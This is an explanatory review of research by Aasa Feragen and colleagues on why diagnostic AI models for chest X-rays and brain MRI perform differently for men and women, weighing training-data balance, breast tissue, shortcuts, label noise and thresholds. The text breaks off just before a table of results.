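# Aasa Feragen and coauthors on sex differences in AI diagnosis from chest X-rays and brain MRI

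## What is a sex gap in diagnostic AI, and what could cause it?

Diagnostic AI models take a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and return a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Many are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn from labelled examples which image features go with the diagnosis. Some diagnostic models have a sex gap, which is a difference in diagnostic performance between male and female patients. Sex here means the sex recorded in the dataset, which the research papers call both "sex" and "gender". If women fare worse because the model learned from too few women, adding more images of women should help, but it may change little if the gap has another cause.

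Aasa Feragen, a full professor at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), has studied that question of cause with a few colleagues. Her work combines machine learning, mathematics and healthcare, according to TrustMind's profile *Aasa Feragen*. Eike Petersen was a postdoctoral researcher at DTU and later moved to the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine MEVIS in Germany. Nina Weng works at DTU. Melanie Ganz works in computer science at the University of Copenhagen and in neurobiology at Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital. Sune Holm works in the University of Copenhagen's Department of Food and Resource Economics. A grant of 2.6 million kroner to Feragen, described on the Neurobiology Research Unit's page *Bias and fairness in medicine*, helped fund three studies. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) asked whether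 the share of women in the training data changes how well models detect Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) asked whether breast tissue makes women's chest X-rays harder to classify. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of images on which chest X-ray models fail, and asked whether features such as chest drains explain the gap between men and women.

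### Ranking and threshold

Whether a model has a sex gap depends partly on the metric. The usual metric in this literature is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To act on a score, a clinic also needs a decision threshold, and the model labels every case that scores at or above the threshold as diseased. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model labels as diseased. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it labels as diseased.

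Suppose a model scores six men and six women, and gives every woman 0.15 more than the corresponding man:

| | Scores with the disease | Scores without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Women | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 |

Three diseased and three healthy men can be paired in nine ways. The diseased man has the higher score in eight of these pairs. In the ninth, he scores 0.40 and the healthy man scores 0.50. The AUROC for men is therefore 8/9. Adding 0.15 to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC for women is also 8/9, and there is no gap by this measure.

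With a threshold of 0.60 for everyone, the model catches two of the three diseased men and two of the three diseased women, a sensitivity of 2/3 for both. No healthy man scores 0.60 or higher, but one healthy woman scores 0.65, so the false positive rate is 0 for men and 1/3 for women. A separate threshold of 0.75 for women would lower their false positive rate to 0 and keep their sensitivity at 2/3, without retraining the model. A gap in the ranking is harder to fix. If the model had separated diseased from healthy women less well than it did men, moving the threshold would only have reduced missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

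Real models show both kinds of gap. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) tested a pneumonia detector on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 diseased and 250 healthy cases of each sex. They used the same threshold for both sexes. The AUROC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.091. The model correctly flagged 200 of the sick women and 205 of the sick men, but it also flagged 73 healthy women and 55 healthy men.

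It is less clear how common each kind is. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) reports on 117 chest X-ray models and five public datasets. In four of the datasets, no model had a significant sex difference in AUROC. In the fifth, PadChest, 8 of 54 models did, and seven of those detected an enlarged heart and did better on women. Significant differences in false positive rate were far more common: 93 of 117 models had one in one dataset and 55 of 117 in another, though none of 54 did in a third. These results are good evidence that thresholds deserve more attention than they get, but weaker evidence that rankings are equal, because in the analysis that separated patients by hospital, an AUROC difference typically had to exceed about 0.035 to count as significant.

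Other recent work finds larger ranking gaps, or almost none. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one model had an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, a large public US dataset of chest X-rays. The model also performed better for men on the other datasets. On the other relevant public US dataset, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), *CLARiTy* (2025) reports 0.809 and 0.806 for one version of its model. The *CLARiTy* figures are averages over many diseases, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel out. Feragen is not an author of any of these four papers. Her own group's two chest X-ray studies compare the sexes by AUROC, so they measure gaps in ranking and would miss a gap that exists only at the threshold.

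### The gap that balanced data did not close

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues in Argentina set off the search for causes with *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained a CNN to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH dataset, which holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They varied the proportion of women in the training set from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points and tested each model on men and women separately. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data. The male and female portions contained the same number of images of each disease. The group repeated the tests on CheXpert and with two other CNN designs.

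Models did consistently worse on the sex that was missing from their training data. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the data, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded, on strong evidence, that developers and regulators should pay attention to the sex balance of datasets.

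One of their figures also shows a result that their text doesn't discuss. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, a theoretical paper with Feragen as senior author. For pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), models did worse on women than on men even after training only on women, so a shortage of women in the training data cannot explain the gap. The gap was even larger with a balanced training set. Petersen and colleagues found no disease that clearly showed the reverse pattern.

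### How breast tissue became a suspect

In a short workshop paper, *Assessing Bias in Medical AI*, Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021) pointed out an oddity in the pneumothorax result: the model that performed best for women performed even better for men, yet it was the worst of all the models for men. Balancing the data had not produced equal performance, so they inferred that the task itself "appears to be more challenging for one group than for another". For chest X-rays, they saw "a plausible biological explanation": "women's breasts occlude the imaged organs, resulting in poorer image contrast".

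The paper offers no further argument for the breast tissue explanation. It reports no experiment to test it and cites no radiological source, although the idea was plausible, since radiologists had been writing about confusing breast shadows since at least 1958. On the next page, in the discussion of ethics, Ganz and colleagues drop the hedge and treat this guess as a premise, writing that "the performance inequality is due to biological differences between the groups".

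The premise matters because the paper is more broadly about when unequal performance is unfair. Its second case is depression, where the sources of bias are probably social. One study that Ganz and colleagues cite found that men answered diagnostic questionnaires differently when they expected a diagnosis to lead to significant treatment, but women did not. Another found that the measured prevalence among men changed when the criteria included aggressive symptoms. A model trained on existing diagnoses would probably under-diagnose men too.

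Many formal definitions of fairness require equal error rates across groups. Ganz and colleagues object that a developer can satisfy such a definition by making the model worse for the better-served group, which helps no patient. They also ask whether a biological origin excuses a gap. If women's X-rays are harder to read, one could call that bad luck, or equally hold that society owes women better imaging methods, as it compensates for other natural disadvantages. Ganz and colleagues leave that open and recommend, among other things, that developers report performance by subgroup and test how models trained on one group perform on another. The ethical question is a general one, but it applies to chest X-rays only if breasts do make women's images harder to read, which nobody had yet checked.

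Petersen, Holm and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2023 that this explanation "might explain" the result, and Enzo Ferrante, who was last author on the 2020 study, took it up in a chapter a year later. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) presents the remaining gap as an example of a task being intrinsically harder in one group, then cites experiments by Weng and colleagues as a challenge to that reading.

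### What each explanation predicts

Petersen, Holm and colleagues supply a way to keep the candidates apart. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on different samples of patients. Its expected squared error in a group of patients then splits into three parts:

*expected error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error*

Bias is how far the model's average prediction lies from the best possible one. Variance is how much its predictions change from one training sample to the next. Irreducible error is what even a perfect model would get wrong, because the image does not contain enough information to determine the diagnosis. Under-representation of a group in the training data can raise bias and variance for that group, but it cannot change the irreducible error. A breast shadow over the lung would raise the irreducible error, and training on more X-rays of the same kind would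 not reduce it.

If training-set composition were the only cause of sex gaps, a model should be more accurate for whichever sex makes up more of its training data. On a graph of AUROC against the share of women in the training data, the lines for men and women would then cross. In the 2020 study, the lines for pneumothorax did not cross. Composition can still add to such a gap, and it may account for most of the gap in other diseases.

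If the cause is instead physiological, the gap for a given disease should favour the same sex in every dataset, whatever the training mix, because male and female anatomy do not change from one hospital to the next. If breast tissue is the cause, removing the breasts from the image should narrow the gap. If these predictions failed, that would be strong evidence against physiology as the main cause, though it could still have a small effect that stronger influences in a particular dataset hide.

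Shortcuts are a subtler possible cause of a sex gap. A shortcut is a feature that a model uses to predict a disease because it is correlated with the diagnosis in the data, even though it is not a sign of the disease. For example, doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, so a model can perform well by detecting drains. It will then do well on patients who have already been treated but badly on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If drains are distributed differently among men and women, this can produce a sex gap with no anatomical cause. Training only on women would not remove the gap, since the model can learn the shortcut from women and the shortcut may still work better on men. If this shortcut causes the gap, the model should give higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, even when the patient has no pneumothorax. The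 gap should also differ between datasets according to who has drains, and shrink when the men and women in the test set have drains equally often.

Label noise, meaning wrong diagnoses in the dataset, could also produce a real or apparent gap. For example, an image that shows disease might be labeled "no finding". Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, and it can make mistakes. If random errors are more frequent for women, the measured AUROC for women will drop even if the model works equally well for both sexes. Systematic errors are worse because the model learns them, and a test set with the same errors will not reveal the problem. If label noise causes a gap, the gap should change when researchers correct the labels or select images with more reliable labels.

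Confounders are factors such as age or treatment that differ between the sexes and also affect measured performance. Petersen, Holm and colleagues give the example of a model that does poorly on elderly patients. If more of the women than the men are elderly, the model will seem to do worse on women. Comparing men and women of the same age should then shrink the gap. A confounder can also hide a real problem. Ferrante and Echeveste note that groups with poor access to care tend to arrive with more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so the model appears to perform better on them.

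The 2020 experiment rules out the sex composition of the training data as the full explanation for the pneumothorax gap. It gives no reason to favor breast tissue over the other explanations, because physiology, shortcuts, label noise and confounders can all make a model perform worse for women even when it is trained only on women. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing the same disease across datasets, or changing the images, the labels or the mix of patients in the test set.

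## Does the sex mix of the training data matter in Alzheimer's detection from MRI?

Larrazabal and colleagues found that chest X-ray models do worse on a sex that is missing from their training data. Petersen and colleagues asked whether the same is true of models trained on brain scans, where breast tissue doesn't obscure the image. They varied the share of women in training sets drawn from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research collection of brain scans and clinical records. They also compared a CNN with a much simpler model that uses a few measurements chosen by hand.

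The study used one MRI scan per person:

| Group | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 181 | 154 | 335 |
| Healthy | 282 | 366 | 648 |
| Progressive mild cognitive impairment | 149 | 105 | 254 |
| Stable mild cognitive impairment | 155 | 105 | 260 |

Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. It counted as progressive if the person was diagnosed with Alzheimer's within five years of the scan, and as stable if they were not and a follow-up diagnosis in years three to five confirmed this. The models were trained only on people with Alzheimer's and healthy people, then tested on distinguishing Alzheimer's from healthy and progressive from stable impairment. The second task is harder because the damage is subtler and the models were not trained on it.

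### Hand-chosen and learned features

The simple model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability:

*P(Alzheimer's) ≈ σ(θ₁ · Age + θ₂ · ICV + θ₃ · HCV + θ₄ · ECV)*

HCV is the volume of the hippocampus and ECV that of the entorhinal cortex next to it. Both regions are involved in memory and shrink early in Alzheimer's. ICV is the volume inside the skull. It helps distinguish a shrunken hippocampus from one that is small because the head is small, which matters here because men have larger heads on average. Sex is not an input to the model. Training sets the four weights θ, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1.

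The CNN takes the whole 3D scan, about 6.6 million points, after software has removed the skull from the image and aligned the brain to a common template. The network has about 337,000 adjustable parameters.

There is good reason to expect the simple model to work better than a CNN when the population changes. A model fails in a new population if it relies on features whose link to the disease is different there. The hippocampus shrinks in both men and women with Alzheimer's, so weights learned from men should work reasonably well for women. A CNN can use anything in the scan, including shortcuts. The simple model is more stable because it ignores the rest of the scan, but it also loses any useful information there, and its accuracy depends on which measurements are chosen. If hippocampal volume had a different link to Alzheimer's in women, the simple model would fail too.

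### How the experiment varied the share of women

Petersen and colleagues set aside five non-overlapping test sets of 100 people, each with 25 men and 25 women with Alzheimer's and 25 men and 25 women who were healthy. For each test set, they built training sets of 379 people from the rest, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% women. Alzheimer's cases made up 34.1% of every training set. They reused the same people across training sets where they could, so that the sets differed in little besides sex.

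The researchers used a fifth of each training set for validation, to decide when to stop training and where to set the decision threshold. For the logistic regression, they used each fifth in turn, so 5 test sets × 5 sex mixes × 5 validation sets gave 125 runs. Each CNN took about twelve hours to train, so they trained only two for each combination of test set and sex mix, or 50 in total.

The group then fitted straight lines to performance against the share of women in the training set, separately for male and female test subjects. A slope of 0.05 would mean that AUROC rises by 0.05 between an all-male and an all-female training set. If the results matched those for chest X-rays, the slope would be positive for women and negative for men. Two models, two tasks, two metrics (AUROC and accuracy) and two sexes make 16 slopes, and with that many tests one may look significant by chance. A Bonferroni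 correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

### The simple model won, and the sex mix hardly affected it

The logistic regression did significantly better than the CNN on average, and its performance did not depend on the sex mix. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 25 CNN runs and training sets of 400, every slope for the logistic regression was below 0.004, so going from only men to only women in the training data changed performance by less than half a percentage point. Slopes this small are more convincing evidence that the mix didn't matter than a non-significant result alone, which can also come from a noisy experiment. In the same version, the logistic regression did slightly but significantly better on women than on men in both tasks, a gap that the training mix cannot explain.

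Even with hand-chosen features, however, the logistic regression was sensitive to the age mix of its training data. In a supplementary analysis, Petersen and colleagues split people at age 73 and varied the share of younger people instead. On the Alzheimer's task, the model's accuracy for younger people rose by about seven percentage points as their share of the training data went from none to all, even though age was one of its inputs. This makes the lack of a trend for sex more credible, because it shows that the design can detect an effect of training-set composition.

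Petersen and colleagues note that the CNN might come out ahead with larger datasets, though theirs was of typical size for the field.

### Did more women really help the CNN?

The CNN's results are harder to interpret. Petersen and colleagues concluded that it generally improved for both sexes when the training data included more women. But only three of its eight slopes were significant, those for men's AUROC and for both sexes' accuracy on the impairment task. None were significant on the task the group had trained the model for. The only significant evidence that women benefited is therefore in accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold as well as on how the model ranks patients.

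The p-values overstate the evidence for even these three results, because the test assumes that the runs are independent. More runs on the same people can lower a p-value without showing that the result would hold for other people. All 50 runs used the same 514 people with mild cognitive impairment, 304 men and 210 women, so any peculiarity of that group affected every run. The training sets also overlapped heavily. An all-female training set needed 129 women with Alzheimer's (34.1% of 379), and those were all who remained after 25 had gone into the test set. Any two all-female training sets made for different test sets therefore shared 104 of their 129 women with Alzheimer's.

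The group's interpretation is fragile, as it changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, with half as many CNN runs on the same data, only the slopes for men on the impairment task were significant. The group concluded that the sex mix had little effect and linked this to research that finds only limited sex differences in brain scans. In the final version, they attributed the apparent benefit of training on women to sex differences in the disease.

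Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that preprocessing may have made the effect of the sex mix look smaller than it is. The software that measures brain regions and aligns the scans relies on atlases, which are reference maps built from the brains of other people, both men and women. Even a model trained only on men therefore used some information about women. They add that clinical tools usually rely on atlases too, so the experiment is close to real use in this respect.

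The scanners are another possible confounder. Of the people with Alzheimer's, 52% had a scan on a weaker 1.5-tesla machine, against 34% of the healthy people. In the impairment groups, the figures were 72% for progressive cases and 47% for stable ones. A CNN that recognised the type of scanner could therefore do better than chance on both tasks without detecting any disease. If this imbalance differed between men and women, changing the share of women in the training data would change how useful the scanner was as a shortcut. This is speculative, but the effect would appear in both sexes in the test set, as the reported pattern does.

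### An untested explanation

Petersen and colleagues suggested that the CNN might learn more from women because the disease differs between the sexes, and that women may be diagnosed earlier. If so, women's scans would show subtler damage, and a model trained on them might be better at detecting mild impairment in either sex. The idea fits the results, since only the impairment task had significant slopes. But the group did not test it, for example by matching men and women on disease severity.

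Other research gives it little support. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) compared the clinical severity of men and women in ADNI after matching them for age. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of thinking and memory, women with Alzheimer's averaged 22.9 and men 22.8. Neither this test nor a second scale showed a significant difference, and a third showed only weak differences in some samples. However, according to the review *Considerations in Alzheimer's Disease in Women*, women tend to have better verbal skills, which may mask early decline and delay diagnosis. *Relationship of sex differences in cortical thickness and memory*, which analyzed ADNI scans, found that in several brain regions women's cortex stayed fairly stable up to mild impairment, then thinned more sharply than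 men's. This could make women with Alzheimer's unusually clear training examples, but it would not explain why the benefit appeared only on the impairment task.

Klingenberg and colleagues also found a much larger sex gap than Petersen's group had reported for the logistic regression. Their CNN reached an AUROC of 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. They had trained it on equal numbers of men and women, so an imbalance in the training data cannot explain the gap. The two performance curves did not cross, so no shared threshold would have given equal results. The size of the gap is uncertain because each test set contained only 18 people with Alzheimer's. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that men can tolerate more Alzheimer's damage before showing symptoms. Some men labelled healthy would then have brains that look diseased, making them harder to distinguish from men with Alzheimer's.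 Klingenberg and colleagues had too little data to vary the sex ratio as Petersen's group did.

A recent test with newer models does not support the idea that women's scans are better training material. *A4-MR* (2026) introduces a model that turns brain MRI scans into general-purpose features, on which its developers trained small classifiers for particular diseases. For Alzheimer's, a classifier trained only on women scored 82.8 on women and 85.3 on men (AUROC × 100). One trained only on men scored 84.8 and 85.9, and neither difference was significant. Training on everyone gave 87.0 and 89.2, which suggests that adding patients of either sex helped more than choosing the right sex. In the same comparison on ADNI with another model, MedImageInsight, the classifier trained on women scored 9.2 points lower on women than the one trained on men.

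### The same test on skin cancer

Petersen later joined a group that applied the Alzheimer's study design to skin cancer. In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) used 1,179 skin lesions from a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. Feragen was not an author. Their logistic regression used ten hand-chosen features based on signs that dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry and colour. Their CNN was pretrained on everyday photographs. They again varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100%, with 125 runs for the logistic regression and 50 for the CNN, though the CNN runs covered only two of the five test sets.

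Neither model's performance depended significantly on the sex mix of the training data. The CNN's accuracy for women came closest, rising with their share of the data (p = 0.04), but it missed the corrected threshold of 0.006. These results match the Alzheimer's study for the logistic regression but don't reproduce the CNN's apparent benefit from training on women.

Yet the CNN did better on men, with an average AUROC of 0.758 against 0.716 for women (p = 0.007). The logistic regression showed no significant sex gap, at 0.727 for men and 0.745 for women. Petersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the simpler model is more robust. The p-value has the same weakness as before, because it compares repeated runs on the same few patients. The two test sets held at most 52 patients with Alzheimer's and 52 without for each sex. By a standard approximation, chance variation in which patients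 are included in sets of that size gives the difference in AUROC a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the gap of 0.042. The study therefore shows that a sex gap can appear without any clear effect of the training mix, but it is weak evidence that this CNN would do better on men in general.

### Changing the share of women is not the same as linking sex to diagnosis

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) at King's College London also used ADNI, and in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* they found that sex imbalance in the training data harmed Alzheimer's detection. This need not contradict the Alzheimer's result, because they tested a different kind of imbalance. They made most training cases fit a pattern, such as Alzheimer's in one sex and healthy brains in the other, and reversed the pattern in the test set. The overall share of Alzheimer's cases stayed the same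 as in an unmanipulated comparison.

A training set can have equal numbers of women and men and still link sex to diagnosis. In an invented example, a training set has 300 people, 100 of them with Alzheimer's. If it contains 225 women and 75 men, and a third of each sex has the disease, knowing someone's sex doesn't help predict the diagnosis. If it instead contains 150 of each sex, with the disease in 90 women and 10 men, a model that calls every woman diseased and every man healthy is right for 230 of the 300 people, or 77%. If the test set reverses the numbers, with 90 diseased men and 10 diseased women, the same rule is right for only 23%.

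The first kind of imbalance tests whether a model trained mostly on one sex works on the other. Even a model that does could use sex as a shortcut when sex predicts the diagnosis, which is what the second kind tests.

A CNN can learn the information it needs for this shortcut. Achara and colleagues trained two kinds of model to identify sex from ADNI scans, and both had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.93. (The F1 score combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right, and 1 is perfect.) In the diagnostic test, performance fell when the link between sex and disease reversed, and it fell more for Alzheimer's cases than for healthy ones. Results generally improved for combinations of sex and diagnosis that had been common in training and got worse for rare ones, as one would expect if the models relied on sex.

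Achara and colleagues also looked at which brain regions the models used. The regions that gained importance when sex predicted the diagnosis tended to be the ones used to recognise sex, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. However, the method tends to produce such a correlation because it subtracts the same baseline from both sets of measurements. When this was accounted for, the result held in both kinds of model for only one of the two sex-linked datasets, so the drop in performance is better evidence. A 2025 study of another kind of imaging, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, also found that performance fell when the disease was more common in one sex in the training data.

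Petersen and colleagues' mixed training sets may have contained an unintended link between sex and diagnosis. They fixed the share of Alzheimer's cases in each training set as a whole, but do not report fixing it separately for men and women in the mixed sets. In their ADNI sample, 39% of the men and 30% of the women in the Alzheimer's and healthy groups had the disease. If the mixed training sets kept some of that difference, being male was a weak clue to the diagnosis. This could have affected the CNN's results at 25, 50 and 75% women, but it cannot explain a difference between the all-male and all-female training sets, because a model trained on one sex cannot learn a link between sex and diagnosis.

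## Does breast tissue explain the gap in chest X-ray diagnosis?

Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue makes women's chest X-rays harder for models to read. An X-ray image records how much radiation passes through the body, so air-filled lungs look dark and denser tissue looks pale. Breast tissue absorbs radiation that would otherwise reach the detector, which leaves the lung behind it underexposed and reduces the contrast between healthy and diseased areas. According to Ferrante and Echeveste, a breast shadow can also hide a patch of disease from radiologists or confuse them, and as a result they often examine the base of the lungs less effectively in women.

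Pneumothorax, the disease that prompted the guess about breast tissue, doesn't fit that guess especially well. When a patient is upright, air that escapes around the lung usually rises to the top of the chest, above the breasts. It can collect lower down if the patient lies on their back. Breast shadows would more plausibly hide pneumonia or fluid near the base of the lungs.

### One image per patient

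Some patients have far more images than others, up to 89 in CheXpert and 184 in NIH. More than half of the people with a disease have over five images, but fewer than a quarter of the healthy people do. A model trained on all the images therefore learns a lot about a few very sick people, and randomly dividing the patients can produce very different training and test sets.

Labels may also be less reliable for people with many images. A radiologist who compares a new X-ray with an earlier one may write only "no change from previous". The software that turns reports into labels tends to record this as "no finding", even if the earlier image showed disease.

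Weng and colleagues therefore used one image per patient, choosing one labelled with a disease if there was any. Suppose a man has ten X-rays, and the software labelled one "pneumothorax" and the next "no finding" because the report said nothing had changed. A random draw would pick the pneumothorax image only one time in ten and might pick the mislabelled one, while the group's method always picks the pneumothorax image. The group also kept each disease equally common in the training, validation and test sets, but let its frequency differ between the sexes, as it does in real patients. Every test set had equal numbers of men and women.

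Weng and colleagues compared their method, which preferred diseased images, with two others for three diseases. One took a random image from each patient, and the other used every image, as Larrazabal and colleagues had done. Models scored considerably higher with the preference for diseased images than with random selection, especially on NIH. The researchers interpret this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong, and that NIH has more of these errors than CheXpert.

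The improvement may have another cause. If researchers prefer diseased images, a person counts as healthy only if none of their images has the disease label. A random draw also puts people who had the disease at another time into the healthy group, and their lungs may still show traces of it. Such images are hard to classify even if every label is right. The group also trained pneumonia models with one sampling method and tested them with another. Results on CheXpert were fairly stable, but performance on NIH fell when the test set included every image. Wrong labels in NIH could explain the drop, as could a mix of healthy images that is harder to classify.

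Other evidence confirms that label errors are a serious problem, and the sampling method addresses only part of it. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists each review 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either dataset. Agreement was below 40% for pneumothorax on CheXpert, but relatively high for "no finding". Some of this reflects the difficulty of the task, since the radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. But if many disease labels are wrong, preferring diseased images also keeps the false ones, and a patient with many images has more chances of getting a false label.

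### Pneumothorax favours men in one dataset and women in the other

Weng and colleagues used this sampling method to train a separate CNN for each disease in each dataset, with training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women. They repeated everything on ten random splits of the patients.

Six diseases appear in both datasets. The mix of men and women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases. But in most combinations of disease and dataset, models did not always perform better on the majority sex, so the mix was not the only cause of the gap. On NIH, models were better at detecting pneumothorax in men even after training only on women, as in the 2020 study. CheXpert showed the opposite pattern, with better detection in women.

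The reversal is a problem for any explanation based on anatomy alone, which predicts a gap in the same direction in both datasets.

### Cropping out the breasts

Weng and colleagues then cut off the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap did not close.

This is fairly good evidence against breast shadows as the main cause of the gap, particularly for pneumothorax, because much of its visible sign is often in the part of the X-ray that remains after cropping. It is less informative about diseases at the base of the lungs, because the crop removed signs of those diseases along with the breasts. A model given images without the base of the lungs is doing a different task, and a gap in its performance on that task may have a different cause.

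A fixed cut is also a crude way to remove breast tissue, because breasts differ in size and position and some tissue may remain above the line. If a hospital's software adjusts contrast across the whole image, breasts could affect the upper part too. The gap may also have shrunk slightly without closing, so breast shadows could still explain a small part of it. Comparing women with more and less breast tissue would be a more direct test, since the images would still show the whole lungs.

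Cropping also leaves most other physical differences in place, so the experiment tested only one physiological explanation. For example, men and women differ on average in chest and lung size, and the upper part of an X-ray still shows this.

### The large gap depended on the test set

Weng and colleagues also took pneumothorax models trained on equal numbers of men and women from one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of which dataset the models were trained on.

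A model trained on CheXpert had never seen an NIH image, so it could not have learned its gap from NIH images. Something about the NIH test set must make men's cases easier to separate from healthy images than women's. The cause could be the patients, the image quality, the labels, or a shortcut that models learn from either dataset but that helps more with men in NIH.

The models performed better for women on CheXpert, but the gap was not large. It is therefore safer to describe the reversal as a large gap in one dataset that did not appear in the other than as two equally strong gaps in opposite directions.

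Label noise could explain this pattern if NIH has more wrong labels, as the sampling comparison suggests, and if those errors are more common among women. Weng and colleagues did not measure label errors separately by sex. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists' uncertainty on CheXpert was similar across patient groups, and concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of group differences. This is weak evidence here because radiologists can be equally uncertain about men and women while the labelling software makes more mistakes for one sex, and because CheXpert does not show the large gap.

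Datasets differ in ways that a model can detect. Rafferty and Rajan trained a CNN to recognise which of four chest X-ray datasets an image came from. It identified 98.5% of images correctly on average, and every NIH image in the test set, even though all the images used the same type of view. Differences in text markers, scanners and image processing probably made this possible. The result makes it plausible that the dataset affects diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the effect differs between men and women.

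### What the reversal can and cannot rule out

A simple model makes the limits of the argument clearer. Let the gap be the AUROC for men minus the AUROC for women, and suppose it has two parts:

*gap in a dataset = b + s*

Here *b* is the effect of the body, which is the same in every dataset, and *s* is an effect specific to the dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is +0.05 in one dataset and −0.01 in another. If *b* is 0, the dataset effects are +0.05 and −0.01, and the body contributes nothing to either gap. If *b* is 0.05, the dataset effects are 0 and −0.06, and the body accounts for the entire gap in the first dataset. We can calculate from the two gaps that the dataset effects differ by 0.06, but we can't calculate *b*.

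A reversal therefore shows that something specific to the datasets affects the gap, so a fixed biological effect cannot be the only cause. Two datasets are too few to show how much biology contributes.

The body's effect on the image may also vary between hospitals. Breast tissue could matter more at a hospital that uses a different exposure or takes more images of patients lying down. A resulting gap in diagnosis would be both physiological and specific to the dataset, so the two explanations are compatible.

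Who gets an X-ray also matters. In PadChest, a large Spanish dataset, 21.8% of men's images but only 6.8% of women's show signs of COPD, a chronic lung disease, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026). From 2009 to 2017, the share of images labelled normal was consistently about 15 to 20 percentage points higher for women. So a model looking for another disease must distinguish it from COPD more often in men, while women without that disease more often have normal lungs. That could produce a sex gap even if male and female lungs were equally easy to read, and the gap would be different at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

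### A firm abstract and a cautious discussion

Weng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their abstract than in their discussion. In the abstract, they write that dataset-specific factors, "not fundamental physiological differences, are the main drivers" of the gap. In the discussion, they write that biological differences "may not be the main driver" and describe the earlier hypotheses as "tentatively rejected". They add that the dataset-specific factors are still unknown.

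The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The cropping results make it unlikely that breast shadows are the main cause, and the comparison of datasets shows that physiology cannot fully explain the gap. Neither experiment measures how much other physical differences contribute.

Olesen and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the 2023 study, are also cautious in their study of chest drains. They write that the earlier study dismissed breast shadows as an explanation for the gap, but that it is still uncertain how much other biological differences contribute.

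Weng's later summaries are even firmer. In *Research Overview*, she lists physiological differences among the potential causes the group ruled out and attributes the gap to chest drains. The summary of her doctoral thesis, *Bias Reasoning and Mitigation in Medical Imaging via Generative and Interpretable Methods*, describes tracing the gap to its "actual source rather than its assumed one". Whether that confidence is justified depends on the chest drain study, because the 2023 experiments did not identify a source.

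### Is there a ranking gap at all?

All of this assumes that models really do rank one sex's images better than the other's. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found little sign of such a difference in most datasets. They took nine ready-made image encoders, which turn an X-ray into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each for up to 13 findings, or 117 models in all.

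For their statistical test, they drew 1,000 new test sets by picking patients at random, with repeats, and including all of each chosen patient's images. The variation between these sets shows how large a gap chance alone could produce. Resampling patients rather than images matters because images of the same person are alike, so 184 X-rays of one patient carry much less information than X-rays of 184 patients.

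Treating images from the same patient as independent can produce spurious differences between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues showed this by shuffling race labels among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false positive rate in 52% of cases at the 5% level. Resampling patients reduced this to about 5%. For AUROC, the figures were 13% and 6%. Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by using one image per patient, although their ten splits reused the same pool of patients and so don't count as ten independent studies.

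The sex differences that Lotfinia and colleagues found within each dataset were as follows:

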